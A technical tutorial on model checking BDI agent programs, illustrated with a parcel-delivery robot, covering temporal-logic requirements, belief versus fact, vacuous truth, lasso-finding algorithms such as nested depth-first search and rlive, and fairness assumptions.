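|---|---|---|
| Belief | B f: f follows from the agent's stored information | Bel: f is in the belief base |
| Goal | G f: f is among the agent's goals | Des: f is a goal waiting for a plan, or the agent intends f |
| Intention | I f: f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | Int: a plan for f is in one of the agent's intentions, including suspended ones |
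| Action | A f: f, by this agent, was the last action to change the environment | Does: f, by this agent, is the next action the environment will carry out |
| Fact | P f: f holds in the environment as something to perceive | f on its own |

Distinguishing goals from intentions helps a developer tell a goal without a plan from a goal whose plan doesn't work. The developer can check □(G d → ◇(I d ∨ B d)), which requires every goal to get a plan eventually unless the agent achieves it some other way. Version A breaks this requirement because the door shuts before the robot has selected a plan, so in s2 the robot has G d but not I d. A robot that wrongly believes the door is open, and so keeps setting off and failing, satisfies the requirement but breaks (2). Dennis and colleagues use a similar formula for the lifting robot in their rescue example: B human → ◇(I free ∨ B free).

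The interpreters built for AJPF keep no separate list of goals but derive them from the agent's intentions, including suspended ones. So if the agent suspends the delivery, G d stays true, and the agent can sleep forever without violating (4). If the interpreter discards the whole intention, G d becomes false and (4) fails, as it should. The AgentSpeak translation also behaves like version B, because it always removes the selected event from the queue, and the robot's desire with it.

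Neither language has a "next" operator, which would describe the state immediately after the current one. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* that they left it out of AJPF partly because it complicates the checking algorithm and partly because the next step of a BDI program is hard to define. A step could be one rule of the interpreter or one full reasoning cycle. AJPF generally checks properties at the end of a full cycle, which keeps the search smaller but can miss a belief that the agent adds and deletes within one cycle. "Eventually" and "until" are less sensitive to the choice of step than "next" would be, but a developer still needs to know when AJPF checks properties.

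Both languages also deliberately limit what a belief can contain. The f in B f must be an atomic statement without variables or temporal operators, and it can't be about another agent's beliefs. A developer can't write "the robot believes that it will never deliver" by putting □¬d inside B, so the program needs an ordinary belief such as `impossible`, which its plans add at the right moment. A program can record that it has sent a report in the same way. In the rescue example, the searching robot adds a belief `sent` after it messages the lifting robot, and Dennis and colleagues refer to that belief in their requirement.

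AJPF has no W either, but p W q is equivalent to (p U q) ∨ □p, so (4) is still easy to write. It also has no "for all". When Dennis and colleagues required a robot to visit every square of a 3 × 3 grid, they had to write out nine separate conditions. Likewise, a robot with 40 parcels needs 40 copies of (2), each with its own atom. (The AgentSpeak logic can quantify over agents, of which there is always a fixed finite number.)

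### Belief and fact

All the formulas so far describe what the robot believes, but the customer wants an actual parcel, ◇d. Dennis and colleagues nevertheless argue for checking beliefs, replacing □¬bad with □B ¬bad and ◇good with ◇B good.

Their main argument is that checking ◇d requires more assumptions than checking ◇B d. To check ◇d, a developer needs a model of the building, the door and everyone who might open it. Any guarantee then depends on how the model represents them, and those choices are made in executable code that users of the result may never see. To check ◇B d, the developer needs only a list of what the robot might perceive, and the model checker tries every combination. In the rescue example, each time the searching robot requests its perceptions, the model supplies either a sighting of a human or none. The result covers the agent's decisions whatever its sensors report.

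Dennis and colleagues also note that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as the human, given the same information. A pilot with a broken altimeter can make good decisions and still crash. It therefore makes sense to check the agent's decisions separately, as long as nobody treats the result as a guarantee of how the aircraft will behave.

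The price is that a false belief satisfies the requirement. Imagine that the parcel robot had this plan instead:

`deliver: true <- mark_delivered.`

`mark_delivered` only adds the belief that the robot has delivered the parcel. If the interpreter selects the plan, this robot satisfies all four formulas without leaving its charging point. The problem doesn't appear in the example's four states, because the parcel has arrived in s1, the only state where B d holds.

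Real programs contain milder cases. In the published code for the searching robot, the plans add the belief that the robot is at a new square before they call the motor command that moves it there. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been at each of the nine squares. If its wheels were jammed, the robot would form the same beliefs without moving.

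If a belief can come only from a sensor, ◇B good usually fails, because the checker also tries the case where the sensor never reports success, as with the lifting robot in the previous section. If the program adds the belief itself, ◇B good is much easier to prove, but the proof is weaker evidence about the world. Eventually-properties about beliefs therefore tend to hold where a false belief is easiest to produce.

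Inferring a fact from the robot's belief requires an added assumption. If □(B d → d) holds, meaning that the robot never wrongly believes it has delivered, then ◇B d implies ◇d. The rescue example needs more assumptions. Dennis and colleagues assume that the robot believes it sees the human exactly when the two are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays put. If the robot at some point believes it sees the human, they are in the same square, so it has found the human. If it never believes this, it eventually believes it has been in every square. Since its beliefs about its location are correct, it has been in the human's square, where it would have believed it saw the human. This is a contradiction, so the robot must find the human. The argument fails if the human can move, because the two could keep missing each other.

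A requirement can also mix beliefs and facts. Bordini and colleagues modelled two cleaning robots, one that collects garbage and one that burns it in an incinerator. They required that whenever the collector believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator: □((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) → ◇garbage(r2)). This looked correct to them but was false, because the collector can drop the last piece at the incinerator and the other robot can burn it before the collector updates its beliefs. The collector then briefly believes in garbage that no longer exists, and no more will ever arrive. The fault was in the requirement, since the robots had done their job. Replacing the belief with the fact that there is garbage where the collector stands would remove this counterexample.

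Negation causes another confusion. Dennis and colleagues describe □B ¬bad as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that description also fits □¬B bad. The two formulas are equivalent in the AgentSpeak logic, where an agent counts as believing that f is false whenever f is missing from its belief base. In a language that distinguishes not believing something from believing the opposite, an agent with no information satisfies □¬B bad but violates □B ¬bad. The distinction also matters for the honest drop. Not believing that the delivery is possible is a much weaker reason to drop the goal than believing that it is impossible, because an agent that knows nothing about the delivery already meets the first condition.

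### All runs, some run, and still possible

The formulas so far describe single runs, and the program has to satisfy them on every run. Branching-time logics can also express that some run exists. The best known is CTL (computation tree logic), which puts a letter for the runs before a letter for the time. (The letters appear here only in pairs, so G alone still marks a goal.)

- AF p: on all runs from here, p eventually holds.
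- EF p: on some run from here, p eventually holds.
- AG p: on all runs from here, p always holds.
- AG EF p: whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to p. In other words, p is always still possible.

Requiring formula (1) on all runs gives AF B d, which version A violates. Version A does satisfy EF B d at s0, because the door may stay open. It does not satisfy AG EF B d, because it can reach s2 and cannot get from there to s1. Version B has the same three results, but the state it can't recover from is s3.

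EF B d is therefore a very weak requirement for a robot. It can hold through luck with the door, and it does not specify who must act to bring about the delivery. AG EF B d is stronger and often useful, since it rules out states in which the agent is permanently stuck, but it does not guarantee a delivery. In version C, where the door can reopen (s2→s0), delivery is always possible, yet the door could shut in front of the robot every time. The section on fairness discusses whether such a run should count against the robot.

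No formula about single runs can replace AG EF B d. If such a formula existed, all runs of version C would satisfy it, including s0, s2, s0, s2, …, because version C satisfies AG EF B d. A smaller system with only this run would then also satisfy the formula, although in that system the robot can never deliver and AG EF B d is false. Conversely, CTL cannot express the requirement that p eventually becomes permanently true on every run (◇□p). The four formulas of this section can be written in either kind of logic.

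A branching-time formula can also express precisely that a goal is achievable. In the second model suggested in the previous section, where the robot may take any action it is capable of, EF d holds at s2. In version A, EF B d fails at s2. Together, these results show that the goal is achievable but the program will never achieve it. The second model also provides the missing check on an honest drop, because the robot's belief that the delivery is impossible is correct if EF d is false in that model.

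Rao and Georgeff built their theory of agents on this kind of logic. They call a property "optional" if it holds on at least one future path and "inevitable" if it holds on all of them. Their theory requires an agent to believe that its goals are optionally achievable, by its own actions or somebody else's. Programming languages rarely enforce this, so a robot in s2 can have the goal without any belief about whether a way in exists.

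*On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) combines CTL with operators for belief, desire and intention. Its example is a robot that can fetch beer from a refrigerator or answer the door. The robot satisfies the requirement that whenever it believes there is beer, it can bring some back, which is AG(B beer → EF fetched) in the notation used here. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever fetch beer. The doorbell can ring in any state of the model, so on one run it rings forever and the robot fetches nothing.

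La Torre and Parlato follow Rao and Georgeff in saying that an agent believes p if p is true in every world it considers possible, rather than looking p up in a database. Each of those worlds has its own branching future, so the agent can have beliefs about the future, which AJPF excludes. This makes checking harder. La Torre and Parlato prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their method takes time exponential in the number of possible worlds.

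Sometimes a requirement should be stricter than "on some run" but looser than "on all runs". PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, replaces these quantifiers with a bound on probability. The formula P≥0.95[◇B d] means that the runs on which the robot eventually believes it has delivered have a total probability of at least 0.95. (This P is unrelated to AJPF's operator for facts.) Suppose the door shuts before the robot gets there with probability 0.1. Versions A and B then both deliver with probability 0.9, so they meet a bound of 0.9 but not one of 0.95. In version C, if a shut door has the same positive chance of reopening at every step, the robot delivers with probability 1. AF B d is still false because there are infinite runs without delivery, although their total probability is zero.

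Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended AJPF so that it can export its model of a program to Prism, a model checker that accepts PCTL. They had in mind systems where sensors have a known reliability and actions have a known chance of working. Without such figures, the developer has to guess the probabilities, and the result of checking a bound like 0.95 is only as reliable as those guesses.

### Requirements that hold vacuously

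Formulas (2) to (5) begin with "whenever the robot has the goal". A robot that never has the goal satisfies them all, because an implication is true when its condition is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Formula (1) has no such condition, so a robot without the goal would still violate it unless it came to believe that it had delivered.

An agent can fail to adopt a goal because a guard is too narrow or a belief is stale. If a narrower guard made the lifting robot ignore the message about a trapped person, every requirement that starts from the goal of freeing that person would still hold. For an example of a stale belief, suppose the developer uses a single belief, `delivered`, for all parcels, and no plan deletes it. After Monday's delivery, the robot still believes `delivered` on Tuesday, so it doesn't adopt a goal for the new parcel. Formula (2) holds on Tuesday because there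 is no goal, even though the parcel stays in the van.

The remedy is to begin the requirement earlier in the chain of events. The formula for the lifting robot starts from the robot's belief that a human is at some position, so a robot that has the belief and doesn't act on it would violate the formula. For parcels, □(B ordered → ◇G d) requires that a robot that believes a parcel has been ordered eventually has the goal d. The problem remains at this earlier step, because the new formula holds vacuously if no order ever reaches the robot.

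The model of the environment can make a requirement vacuous too. Dennis and colleagues note that perception is the only way the searching robot can come to believe that it sees a human. If they had supplied no perceptions, the checker would have explored only runs without a sighting, and any requirement about what the robot does after a sighting would have passed. Assumptions carry the same risk. The requirement "if the sensors are correct and the door eventually opens, then the robot delivers" holds for every program if the door never opens in the model.

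To guard against this, the developer also checks EF G d, which holds if the robot can ever have the goal. In a tool that accepts only formulas about single runs, the developer can check □¬G d instead. This check should fail, with a counterexample run on which the robot adopts the goal. The parcel robot passes the test because it has the goal in s0. For a larger program, the developer should repeat the test for every condition on the left of an arrow, including each assumption about the environment.

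## How a model checker finds the endless run that breaks the requirement

The run on which version A waits forever is infinite, but it contains only two different states, s0 and s2. Every infinite run of a system with finitely many states must repeat some of them. So if any run violates a formula about single runs, there is also a violating run that consists of a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever. Such a counterexample is called a lasso. A model checker can search for a finite path and a finite cycle instead of following an infinite run.

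### Turning the requirement into an automaton

In *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues describe the usual method in three steps. First, the tool negates the requirement and turns the negation into an automaton. Then it combines the automaton with the program. Finally, it checks whether the combination accepts any run. An accepted run is a run of the program that breaks the requirement.

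The automaton is a Büchi automaton, which has a finite set of states, some of them accepting, and arrows that carry conditions. It reads a run one state at a time and can follow an arrow only if the arrow's condition holds in the state it is reading. It accepts an infinite run if it can read the whole run while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. (Ordinary finite automata accept or reject according to the state they stop in, but an infinite run has no last state.)

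The negation of ◇B d is □¬B d. Its automaton has one state, n, which is accepting, and one arrow:

- n → n if ¬B d

When the automaton reads a state where B d holds, it has no arrow to follow and rejects the run. The automaton needs only one state because each of its states represents what the rest of the run must satisfy, and for □¬B d that requirement never changes. The current state of the run must satisfy ¬B d, and the remaining run must again satisfy □¬B d.

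The requirement □(G d → ◇B d) has the negation ◇(G d ∧ □¬B d): at some point the robot has the goal, and from then on it never believes it has delivered. This takes two states, a starting state w and the accepting state n:

- w → w always
- w → n if G d
- n → n if ¬B d

When G d holds, the automaton in w can either stay there or move to n, and it accepts a run if at least one series of choices meets the acceptance condition. Staying in w only postpones the point from which □¬B d must hold, so w must not be accepting. If it were, the automaton would accept every run, including successful ones.

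In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but this is rarely a problem for requirements as short as these. Negating the formula first takes much less computation than building an automaton for the requirement itself and looking for runs it rejects, because that requires complementing the automaton, which can enlarge it exponentially.

### Combining the automaton with the robot

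Each state of the combination, or product, is a pair of a robot state and an automaton state. One pair leads to another if the robot has an arrow from the first robot state to the second, and the automaton can move from the first automaton state to the second while reading the first robot state. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is accepting.

For version A and the one-state automaton, the product starts at (s0, n), which leads to (s1, n) and (s2, n). The pair (s1, n) has no successors because B d holds in s1. The pair (s2, n) leads back to itself. It is accepting, reachable and on a cycle, so the requirement fails. Dropping the automaton's half of each pair gives the lasso, which starts at s0 and then stays in s2 forever.

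The two-state automaton gives a slightly larger product:

| Pair | Leads to |
|---|---|
| (s0, w) | (s1, w), (s2, w), (s1, n), (s2, n) |
| (s1, w) | (s1, w) |
| (s2, w) | (s2, w), (s2, n) |
| (s1, n) | nothing |
| (s2, n) | (s2, n) |

Three pairs lead back to themselves, but only (s2, n) is accepting. In the loop at (s1, w), the robot has delivered its parcel. In the loop at (s2, w), the robot is stuck, but the automaton has not yet moved to n. The checker can ignore this loop because (s2, n) covers the same behaviour. For version B, the accepting cycle is at (s3, n), and the lasso is s0, s2, then s3 forever.

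### Nested depth-first search

In a product with millions of pairs, the tool needs an efficient way to find an accepting pair that is reachable and can reach itself. Searching separately from each accepting pair could mean exploring the product once for each one. Courcoubetis and colleagues found a method, now known as nested depth-first search, that visits each pair at most twice.

The outer search follows arrows as deep as it can, marks each pair it visits, and backtracks when a pair has no unvisited successors. Before backtracking from an accepting pair, it starts an inner search for a path back to that pair. If the inner search finds one, the tool reports a lasso. Otherwise the outer search continues, and later inner searches skip any pair that an earlier one marked.

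Keeping the marks between inner searches is safe only because of the order in which the searches run. Suppose that accepting state f₁ leads to x, x leads to accepting state f₂, and f₂ leads back to x. If the inner search from f₁ ran first, it would mark x and f₂ without getting back to f₁, and the later search from f₂ would skip x and miss the cycle. Nested search backtracks from f₂ before f₁, so it runs the inner search from f₂ first and finds the cycle.

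The outer search takes the successors of each pair in the table from left to right, so it first goes from (s0, w) to (s1, w). It finds no new pairs there and backtracks without an inner search, because (s1, w) is not accepting. It then visits (s2, w) and (s2, n). When it backtracks from (s2, n), it starts an inner search, which returns to (s2, n) in one step. The tool builds the lasso from the paths of the two searches and stops without visiting the fifth pair, (s1, n).

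The tool can stop early because it can build the product as it searches. In a test from *A Note on On-the-Fly Verification Algorithms* (2005), Schwoon and Esparza's version of nested search found a lasso in a leader election protocol after visiting 214 of 16,685 product states. But if the requirement holds, the search has to cover every reachable state of the product.

The search takes time proportional to the number of states and arrows in the product and needs only two extra bits per state. *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* (Gaiser and Schwoon, 2009) reports that the state descriptions took up nearly all the memory, while the time depended almost entirely on how often the tool computed a state's successors. For an agent program, computing successors can mean running the interpreter, so visiting a state repeatedly may be slow (a later section gives run times).

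To save memory, a tool can use a hash function to assign each state a position in a table and store only a single bit there. If two states get the same position, the search can skip one of them and miss a lasso. Courcoubetis and colleagues point out that the search will never report a false lasso, and they describe the method as more a debugging tool than a verification tool.

Nested search also tends to return long lassos, because it looks for a cycle only when it backtracks. Other algorithms look for strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. These algorithms can report a lasso as soon as they have explored all its arrows. In another check of the leader election protocol, Schwoon and Esparza's nested search went 582 states deep to find a counterexample, while the component-based algorithms went 328 deep. Gaiser and Schwoon's best algorithm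 was about 33% faster on average than the nested search in Spin, a widely used model checker. They recommended replacing nested search in tools that store full state descriptions.

For many requirements, the inner search is unnecessary. The two-state automaton has no arrow from n back to w, so the states on each cycle in the product are either all accepting or all non-accepting. Schwoon and Esparza show that a single depth-first search then finds every accepting cycle by checking for arrows back to states on its current path. They cite an estimate that 95% of the formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns lead to automata with this property, called weak automata. Requirements with fairness assumptions, covered in the next section, often do not lead to weak automata.

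For programs with several agents, tools often use partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring every order of steps that don't affect each other. This can interfere with nested search. The reduction may choose which arrows to explore from a state based on the path the search took to get there. The inner search can arrive by a different path from the outer one, so the two might explore different arrows from the same state. *On nested depth first search* (1996) shows this problem and presents a revised algorithm that is compatible with the reduction.

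### Reading the lasso

A lasso shows that a requirement fails, but the developer still has to find the cause. It helps to check which belief changed last before the cycle, which goal the agent has during the cycle, and which guard is false there.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | s0, then s2 forever | s0, s2, then s3 forever |
| Last belief change before the cycle | `door_open` removed (s0→s2) | `door_open` removed (s0→s2) |
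| Goal during the cycle | G d | none |
| False guard during the cycle | `door_open` | `door_open`, but there is no goal to use the plan for |

For version A, these answers explain why the robot got stuck. It has the goal of delivering, but its only plan requires an open door, and it stopped believing the door was open just before it got stuck. The developer can add a plan for the side entrance or reconsider the guard.

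For version B, the main clue is the missing goal. The cycle shows only an idle robot, so the developer has to go back along the path to s2→s3, the step where the goal disappeared without B d becoming true.

If the relevant guard is true throughout the cycle, the fault may be that the interpreter never selects the plan, or that the plan runs repeatedly without success, as happens when the robot wrongly believes that the door is open. A guard that is true in only some states of the cycle suggests a timing problem.

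The automaton's half of the lasso can also help locate the failure. In a long path with 30 successful deliveries before the failure, the move from w to n marks a state where the robot had a goal that it never later believed it had achieved. The move may come some time after the robot adopted the goal, because the automaton can stay in w for a while.

This search works only if states repeat. Xia, Cimatti and colleagues note in *Avoiding the Shoals* that only finite-state systems guarantee a lasso whenever a requirement fails. Suppose a developer gives the robot a belief that counts its reasoning cycles. Each idle pass in front of the shut door then produces a new state, and the search can continue without ever reaching a repeated one. The developer has to remove the counter from the model or limit its range.

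### Working backwards from success

For a requirement in branching-time logic, the tool can use a different algorithm that needs no automaton. To find the states that satisfy AF B d, meaning those from which every run eventually reaches B d, the tool starts with the set of B d states. It then keeps adding states whose successors are all already in the set, until there are none left to add.

On version A, the set starts as {s1}. The tool can't add s0, because its successor s2 is outside the set, and it can't add s2, because s2's only successor is itself. The set stays at {s1}, so AF B d fails at s0. In version D, the side entrance replaces the no-op with s2→s1. The tool adds s2 in the first round and s0 in the second, so the requirement holds.

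The definition must use the least such set. On version A, the set {s0, s1, s2} also contains the B d states and every state whose successors are all in it, but s2 qualifies only because it is already a member. Using the largest such set would therefore count waiting forever as success. Starting from the B d states prevents this, because each state is added only after all its successors have been added. The round in which a state is added gives the largest number of steps it can be from success. This number falls with each step towards B d, as a liveness proof requires.

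The states left outside the set provide the counterexample. Each has at least one successor that is also outside, since otherwise the tool would have added that state to the set. Following such successors from s0 leads to s2 and then back to s2, which is the same lasso as before.

The running time is again linear in the size of the system and in the length of the formula. The basic algorithm needs the whole state space, so it can't stop early as nested search can, but it gives an answer for every state at once. With a small change, the tool can also compute EF B d, adding a state if at least one of its successors is in the set. On version A this gives {s0, s1}, leaving out s2.

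### Bounded search and false counterexamples

Another approach is to look only for short counterexamples. A bounded model checker writes a Boolean formula that can be made true exactly when some path of k states violates the requirement. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. If none exist, the developer can increase k and try again.

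A finite path can refute a safety property, but it refutes a liveness property only if it closes into a cycle. Cunha (2012), in *Bounded Model Checking of Temporal Formulas with Alloy*, illustrates this using a model of a secure operating-system kernel that passes messages between partitions. He wanted to check that every authorised message eventually reaches its destination. To make this true, he prevented partitions from sending new messages while old ones were waiting. Alloy's analyser still reported a counterexample, in which a message hadn't arrived only because a partition sent it in the last state of the path.

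Cunha's solution, taken from earlier work on bounded model checking, is to accept a path as a counterexample to a liveness property only if an arrow leads from its last state back to a state on the path. Versions A and D of the parcel robot both have the path s0, s2, on which the robot doesn't deliver. In version A, s2 leads back to itself, so the path closes into a lasso and the tool accepts it. In version D, s2 leads only to s1, where the robot has delivered, so the tool correctly rejects the path.

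¬□p and ◇¬p are normally equivalent, but a tool that treats them as equivalent on a finite path with no back loop can go wrong. If p holds in all k states of such a path, this doesn't establish □p, because p could fail later, but it gives no evidence for ◇¬p either. Cunha's translation therefore first moves every negation inwards until it applies only to basic statements.

A failed search at bound k shows only that no counterexample of that size exists. Every finite system has a bound large enough to settle whether any counterexample exists, but for realistic programs that bound is often too large to reach.

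### Liveness checking with a SAT solver

SAT solvers can also prove that a liveness property holds, usually by turning the question into one or more safety checks. A safety checker determines whether a system can reach any of a set of forbidden states. If it can, the checker returns a path to one of them. If not, some checkers return an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states, has no transitions leading out of it, and excludes the forbidden states.

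Xia and colleagues describe several ways to search for an endless run that breaks the requirement. All start from a product in which the requirement holds exactly when no run visits accepting states infinitely often. The liveness-to-safety method adds a second copy of the state's variables, saves one accepting state in it, and checks whether the system can return to that state. This takes only one safety check, but doubling the variables can make it slow. The k-liveness method tries to prove that no run visits accepting states more than k times, raising k after each failure. If the requirement is false, no k is large enough, so the method needs a separate way to find counterexamples.

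The rlive algorithm, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the counterexample one accepting state at a time. It finds a reachable accepting state, then repeatedly looks for another one reachable from the last one's successors. If it reaches the same accepting state twice, it has found a lasso. If it can't reach another, the safety checker's invariant describes a region from which no run can visit accepting states infinitely often. Xia and colleagues call this region a shoal. The algorithm then backtracks and tries other routes, avoiding the shoals it has found, and stops with a proof once they rule out all remaining accepting states.

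In the product for ◇B d, every pair is accepting. On version A, rlive goes from (s0, n) to (s2, n), and from there to (s2, n) again, which gives the lasso. On version D, it also reaches (s2, n), but the only successor is (s1, n), which has no successors. The pair (s1, n) becomes the first shoal. Every successor of (s2, n) is now in a shoal, so (s2, n) joins the shoals too, and then (s0, n) does for the same reason. No accepting pair is left, so the requirement holds. On this example, rlive eliminates the states in the same order in which the AF algorithm adds them.

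Xia and colleagues tested rlive on 223 liveness problems from hardware model-checking competitions, allowing one hour and 8 GB of memory for each. Its best configuration solved 159, proving 66 properties and refuting 93. The strongest competitor, k-liveness combined with bounded search, solved 146, and liveness-to-safety solved 139. The problems were all circuits, which already consist of true/false variables. An agent's beliefs, plans and stack of intentions would first need translating into that form, so the results are weak evidence of how rlive would perform on agent programs.

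A developer can check a model checker's counterexample by replaying the lasso, but a "yes, the requirement holds" often comes without any evidence. One response is to verify the search algorithm itself, as *Automated Verification of Nested DFS* does with Dafny, a language and tool for proving programs correct. But a proof of the algorithm doesn't cover every tool that implements it. Alternatively, a model checker can produce a certificate with each answer.

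Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Certifying rlive*, showed in 2025 that the shoals are enough for such a certificate. Number them in the order of their discovery. The proof then rests on three facts:

- A run either enters a shoal at some point or never visits an accepting state.
- A run in one of the first i shoals stays within those i shoals.
- If it is at an accepting state there, its next state is in one of the first i − 1.

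Each visit to an accepting state therefore forces the run into a smaller collection of shoals. This can happen only a finite number of times, so no run can visit accepting states infinitely often.

Sindoni and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to check these facts for 53 problems that their model checker had proved. PVS confirmed 41 and ran out of memory on the other 12. It nearly always took longer than the model checker, mostly because of how it handled large formulas. The method so far covers only a single fairness condition. A certificate also applies only to the model, so if the developer has described the door wrongly, PVS will still confirm a correct proof, but the result may not hold for the real door.

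### When the agent has no next step

All of these methods look for infinite runs, so they can miss a failure if the model has a state with no successor. In s2, the robot of version A does nothing, so a developer might reasonably leave out the arrow s2→s2. Every method then wrongly reports that the stuck robot satisfies ◇B d, because the model no longer includes its waiting. Nested search finds no cycle through s2. The AF algorithm adds s2 to its set, because a state with no successors has none outside the set, and then adds s0. The rlive algorithm ignores accepting states without successors.

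Many tools therefore add a self-loop to every state that has no successor, in line with Alpern and Schneider's convention that a stopped program repeats its final state forever. This restores the counterexample for version A. But a finished robot in s1 and a stuck robot in s2 now have the same loop, and only the labels on the states distinguish them. The choice of label decides what the check can detect:

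| Label | s1 (delivered) | s2 (stuck) | s3 (goal dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has no step to take | true | true | true |
| The robot has no open goal | true | false | true |
| B d | true | false | false |

If a developer checks that the robot eventually finishes and defines "finished" as having no step to take, versions A and B both pass. Gwendolen's sleep flag has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish finished intentions from suspended ones. Defining "finished" as having no open goal exposes only version A, as formula (3) does. Only a label for the outcome, here B d, exposes both versions.

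General deadlock checks don't solve this problem. Without the added loops, a search for states with no successor reports both s1 and s2, and a developer who gets a warning for every finished job may start to ignore the warnings. With the loops, the search reports neither. Some model checkers let developers mark states where stopping is legitimate, which makes the check useful again as long as they don't mark s2.

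Missing loops also affect a shortcut for checking safety properties. To find a violation of formula (4), which forbids dropping an unachieved goal, a tool only needs to reach the state where the goal is gone, so it doesn't have to find a cycle. Schwoon and Esparza point out that such reachability checks are correct only if every state has a successor. If s3 had none, the shortcut would report version B's silent drop, but a search for cycles would miss it.

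Adding loops automatically doesn't help in a state where the environment can still move. In version C, the door can reopen, so s2 has the arrow s2→s0 as well as the no-op s2→s2. If the developer leaves out the no-op, the tool won't add it, because s2 already has a successor. In the resulting model, a shut door always reopens at the next step, so the search misses the run on which it stays shut forever.

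## Telling a real fault from an unfair run, and repairing it

A lasso shows that the model contains a bad run, but the program may not be at fault, because the run may depend on a door that behaves as no real door does. Version C of the parcel robot, for example, is version A with one more arrow, s2→s0, for a door that can reopen. The robot still waits while the door is shut, but it may now get another chance.

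◇B d still fails. A run without a delivery never visits s1, so it has to stay in s0 and s2 forever, and it can do this in two ways:

- **Shut door:** from some point on the door stays shut, as in s0, s2, s2, s2, …
- **Swinging door:** the door opens and shuts forever, and it always shuts before the robot gets in, as in s0, s2, s0, s2, …

### Fairness assumptions

A fairness assumption excludes runs that forever put off something possible, so the developer checks the requirement only on the remaining runs. An obvious assumption for version C is □◇open, meaning the door is open infinitely often. It excludes the shut-door run but not the swinging-door run, in which the door is open at every other step.

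Two standard assumptions concern actions instead:

- Weak fairness: if an action is possible in every state from some point on, it occurs infinitely often (◇□possible → □◇occurs).
- Strong fairness: if an action is possible infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often (□◇possible → □◇occurs).

In version C, delivery is possible only in s0. The swinging-door run keeps leaving s0, so delivery never stays possible, and weak fairness for delivery doesn't exclude the run. Strong fairness does exclude it, because delivery is possible again and again but never occurs. A successful run satisfies strong fairness even though the robot delivers only once, since delivery is no longer possible in s1.

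On a lasso, "infinitely often" means somewhere in the cycle, and "from some point on" means throughout the cycle. A developer can therefore test an assumption by looking at the cycle alone:

| Assumption | Shut door (cycle s2) | Swinging door (cycle s0, s2) |
|---|---|---|
| □◇open | excludes it | allows it |
| Weak fairness for delivery | allows it | allows it |
| Strong fairness for delivery | allows it | excludes it |

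So ◇B d holds on version C if the developer assumes both □◇open and strong fairness for delivery. Neither is enough alone.

Whether strong fairness is justified depends on the building and the program. It is plausible if the door sometimes stays open for a long time. If the door always shuts after ten seconds and the robot needs thirty, the swinging-door run will happen in practice. The run could also happen because the interpreter always handles sensor events first and a swinging door keeps producing them. Assuming strong fairness would then hide a scheduling fault that the developer could fix.

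### How an assumption hides a fault

Suppose the developer assumes □◇open for version A, where a shut door never reopens. The run s0, s2, s2, … violates the assumption, so the checker discards it. Only s0, s1, s1, … remains, and ◇B d passes. The program hasn't changed, so the robot still gets stuck whenever the door shuts.

The usual tests for vacuity don't catch this, because the robot has the goal in s0 and one run does satisfy the assumption. A better test is whether the assumption can still be satisfied from every reachable state. For □◇open in a finite model, this means checking AG EF open, which fails on version A because of s2 and holds on version C.

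Attaching fairness to an arrow in the model is also safer. Weak fairness for reopening rules out the shut-door run in version C, where the door could reopen at every step but never does. Version A has no arrow for reopening, so the same assumption rules out nothing, and the checker still reports the stuck robot.

On version B, the fairness assumption □◇open even hides a safety violation. The door stays shut forever in s3, so the checker discards every run that contains the silent drop, and formula (4) passes. But the finite path s0, s2, s3 already violates (4), whatever the door does afterwards. Developers should therefore check safety requirements without fairness assumptions.

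### When the robot breaks the assumption itself

In version A, the door makes the assumption false. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot's own supervisor can do so too. A supervisor is a program that chooses which of a robot's capabilities, such as moving or grasping, to use next. Conner and colleagues generate supervisors automatically from a specification made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the robot. A specification is realizable if some strategy meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions.

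In Conner and colleagues' model, a capability reports completion or failure one step after the supervisor activates it, and the environment determines which. An environment that always returns failure can keep the robot from its goal forever, so no strategy can guarantee success and the specification is unrealizable. The developer has to deal with endless failure in the specification, and they compare two ways of doing so.

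Fair-Outcome liveness assumes that the environment satisfies □◇(active → completed at the next step) for each capability that can fail. This is weaker than it looks, because the implication is true at any step where the capability is inactive. If the robot has to log each failure before it tries again, the implication is true at every logging step, so every attempt can still fail without violating the assumption.

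The natural repair is to add a "pending" flag that the supervisor sets when it activates a capability and clears only on completion. The assumption becomes □◇(pending → completed at the next step), so logging steps no longer satisfy it. But the supervisor can choose not to retry after a failure. The flag then stays set, and completion can never come because an inactive capability reports nothing. This makes the assumption false, so the supervisor is no longer required to reach the goal.

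System-Goal liveness instead changes the guarantee to □◇(goal ∨ a capability has just failed). It has no fairness assumption that the supervisor could break. The robot must reach the goal if failures eventually stop, but if they recur forever, even with successes in between, it can satisfy the specification without ever reaching the goal.

Because realizability doesn't rule out abandonment, Conner and colleagues added an auditor that explores the finished strategy. It checks for deadlocks, violations of the rules linking activations to outcomes, and breaches of any limit on consecutive retries. It also checks for goal-unreachable traps, which are groups of states where the strategy can run forever and from which no path leads to the goal. The search takes time proportional to the size of the explored graph.

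For the parcel robot, the trap test would flag s2 in version A. It would pass version C, where a path to delivery always exists, even though the robot may never take it. Conner and colleagues likewise say that a clean result from their auditor doesn't prove that every run reaches the goal.

Six comparisons covered four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated household robot and a quadcopter. Only System-Goal liveness without pending flags gave executable controllers in all six comparisons under both capability encodings tested.

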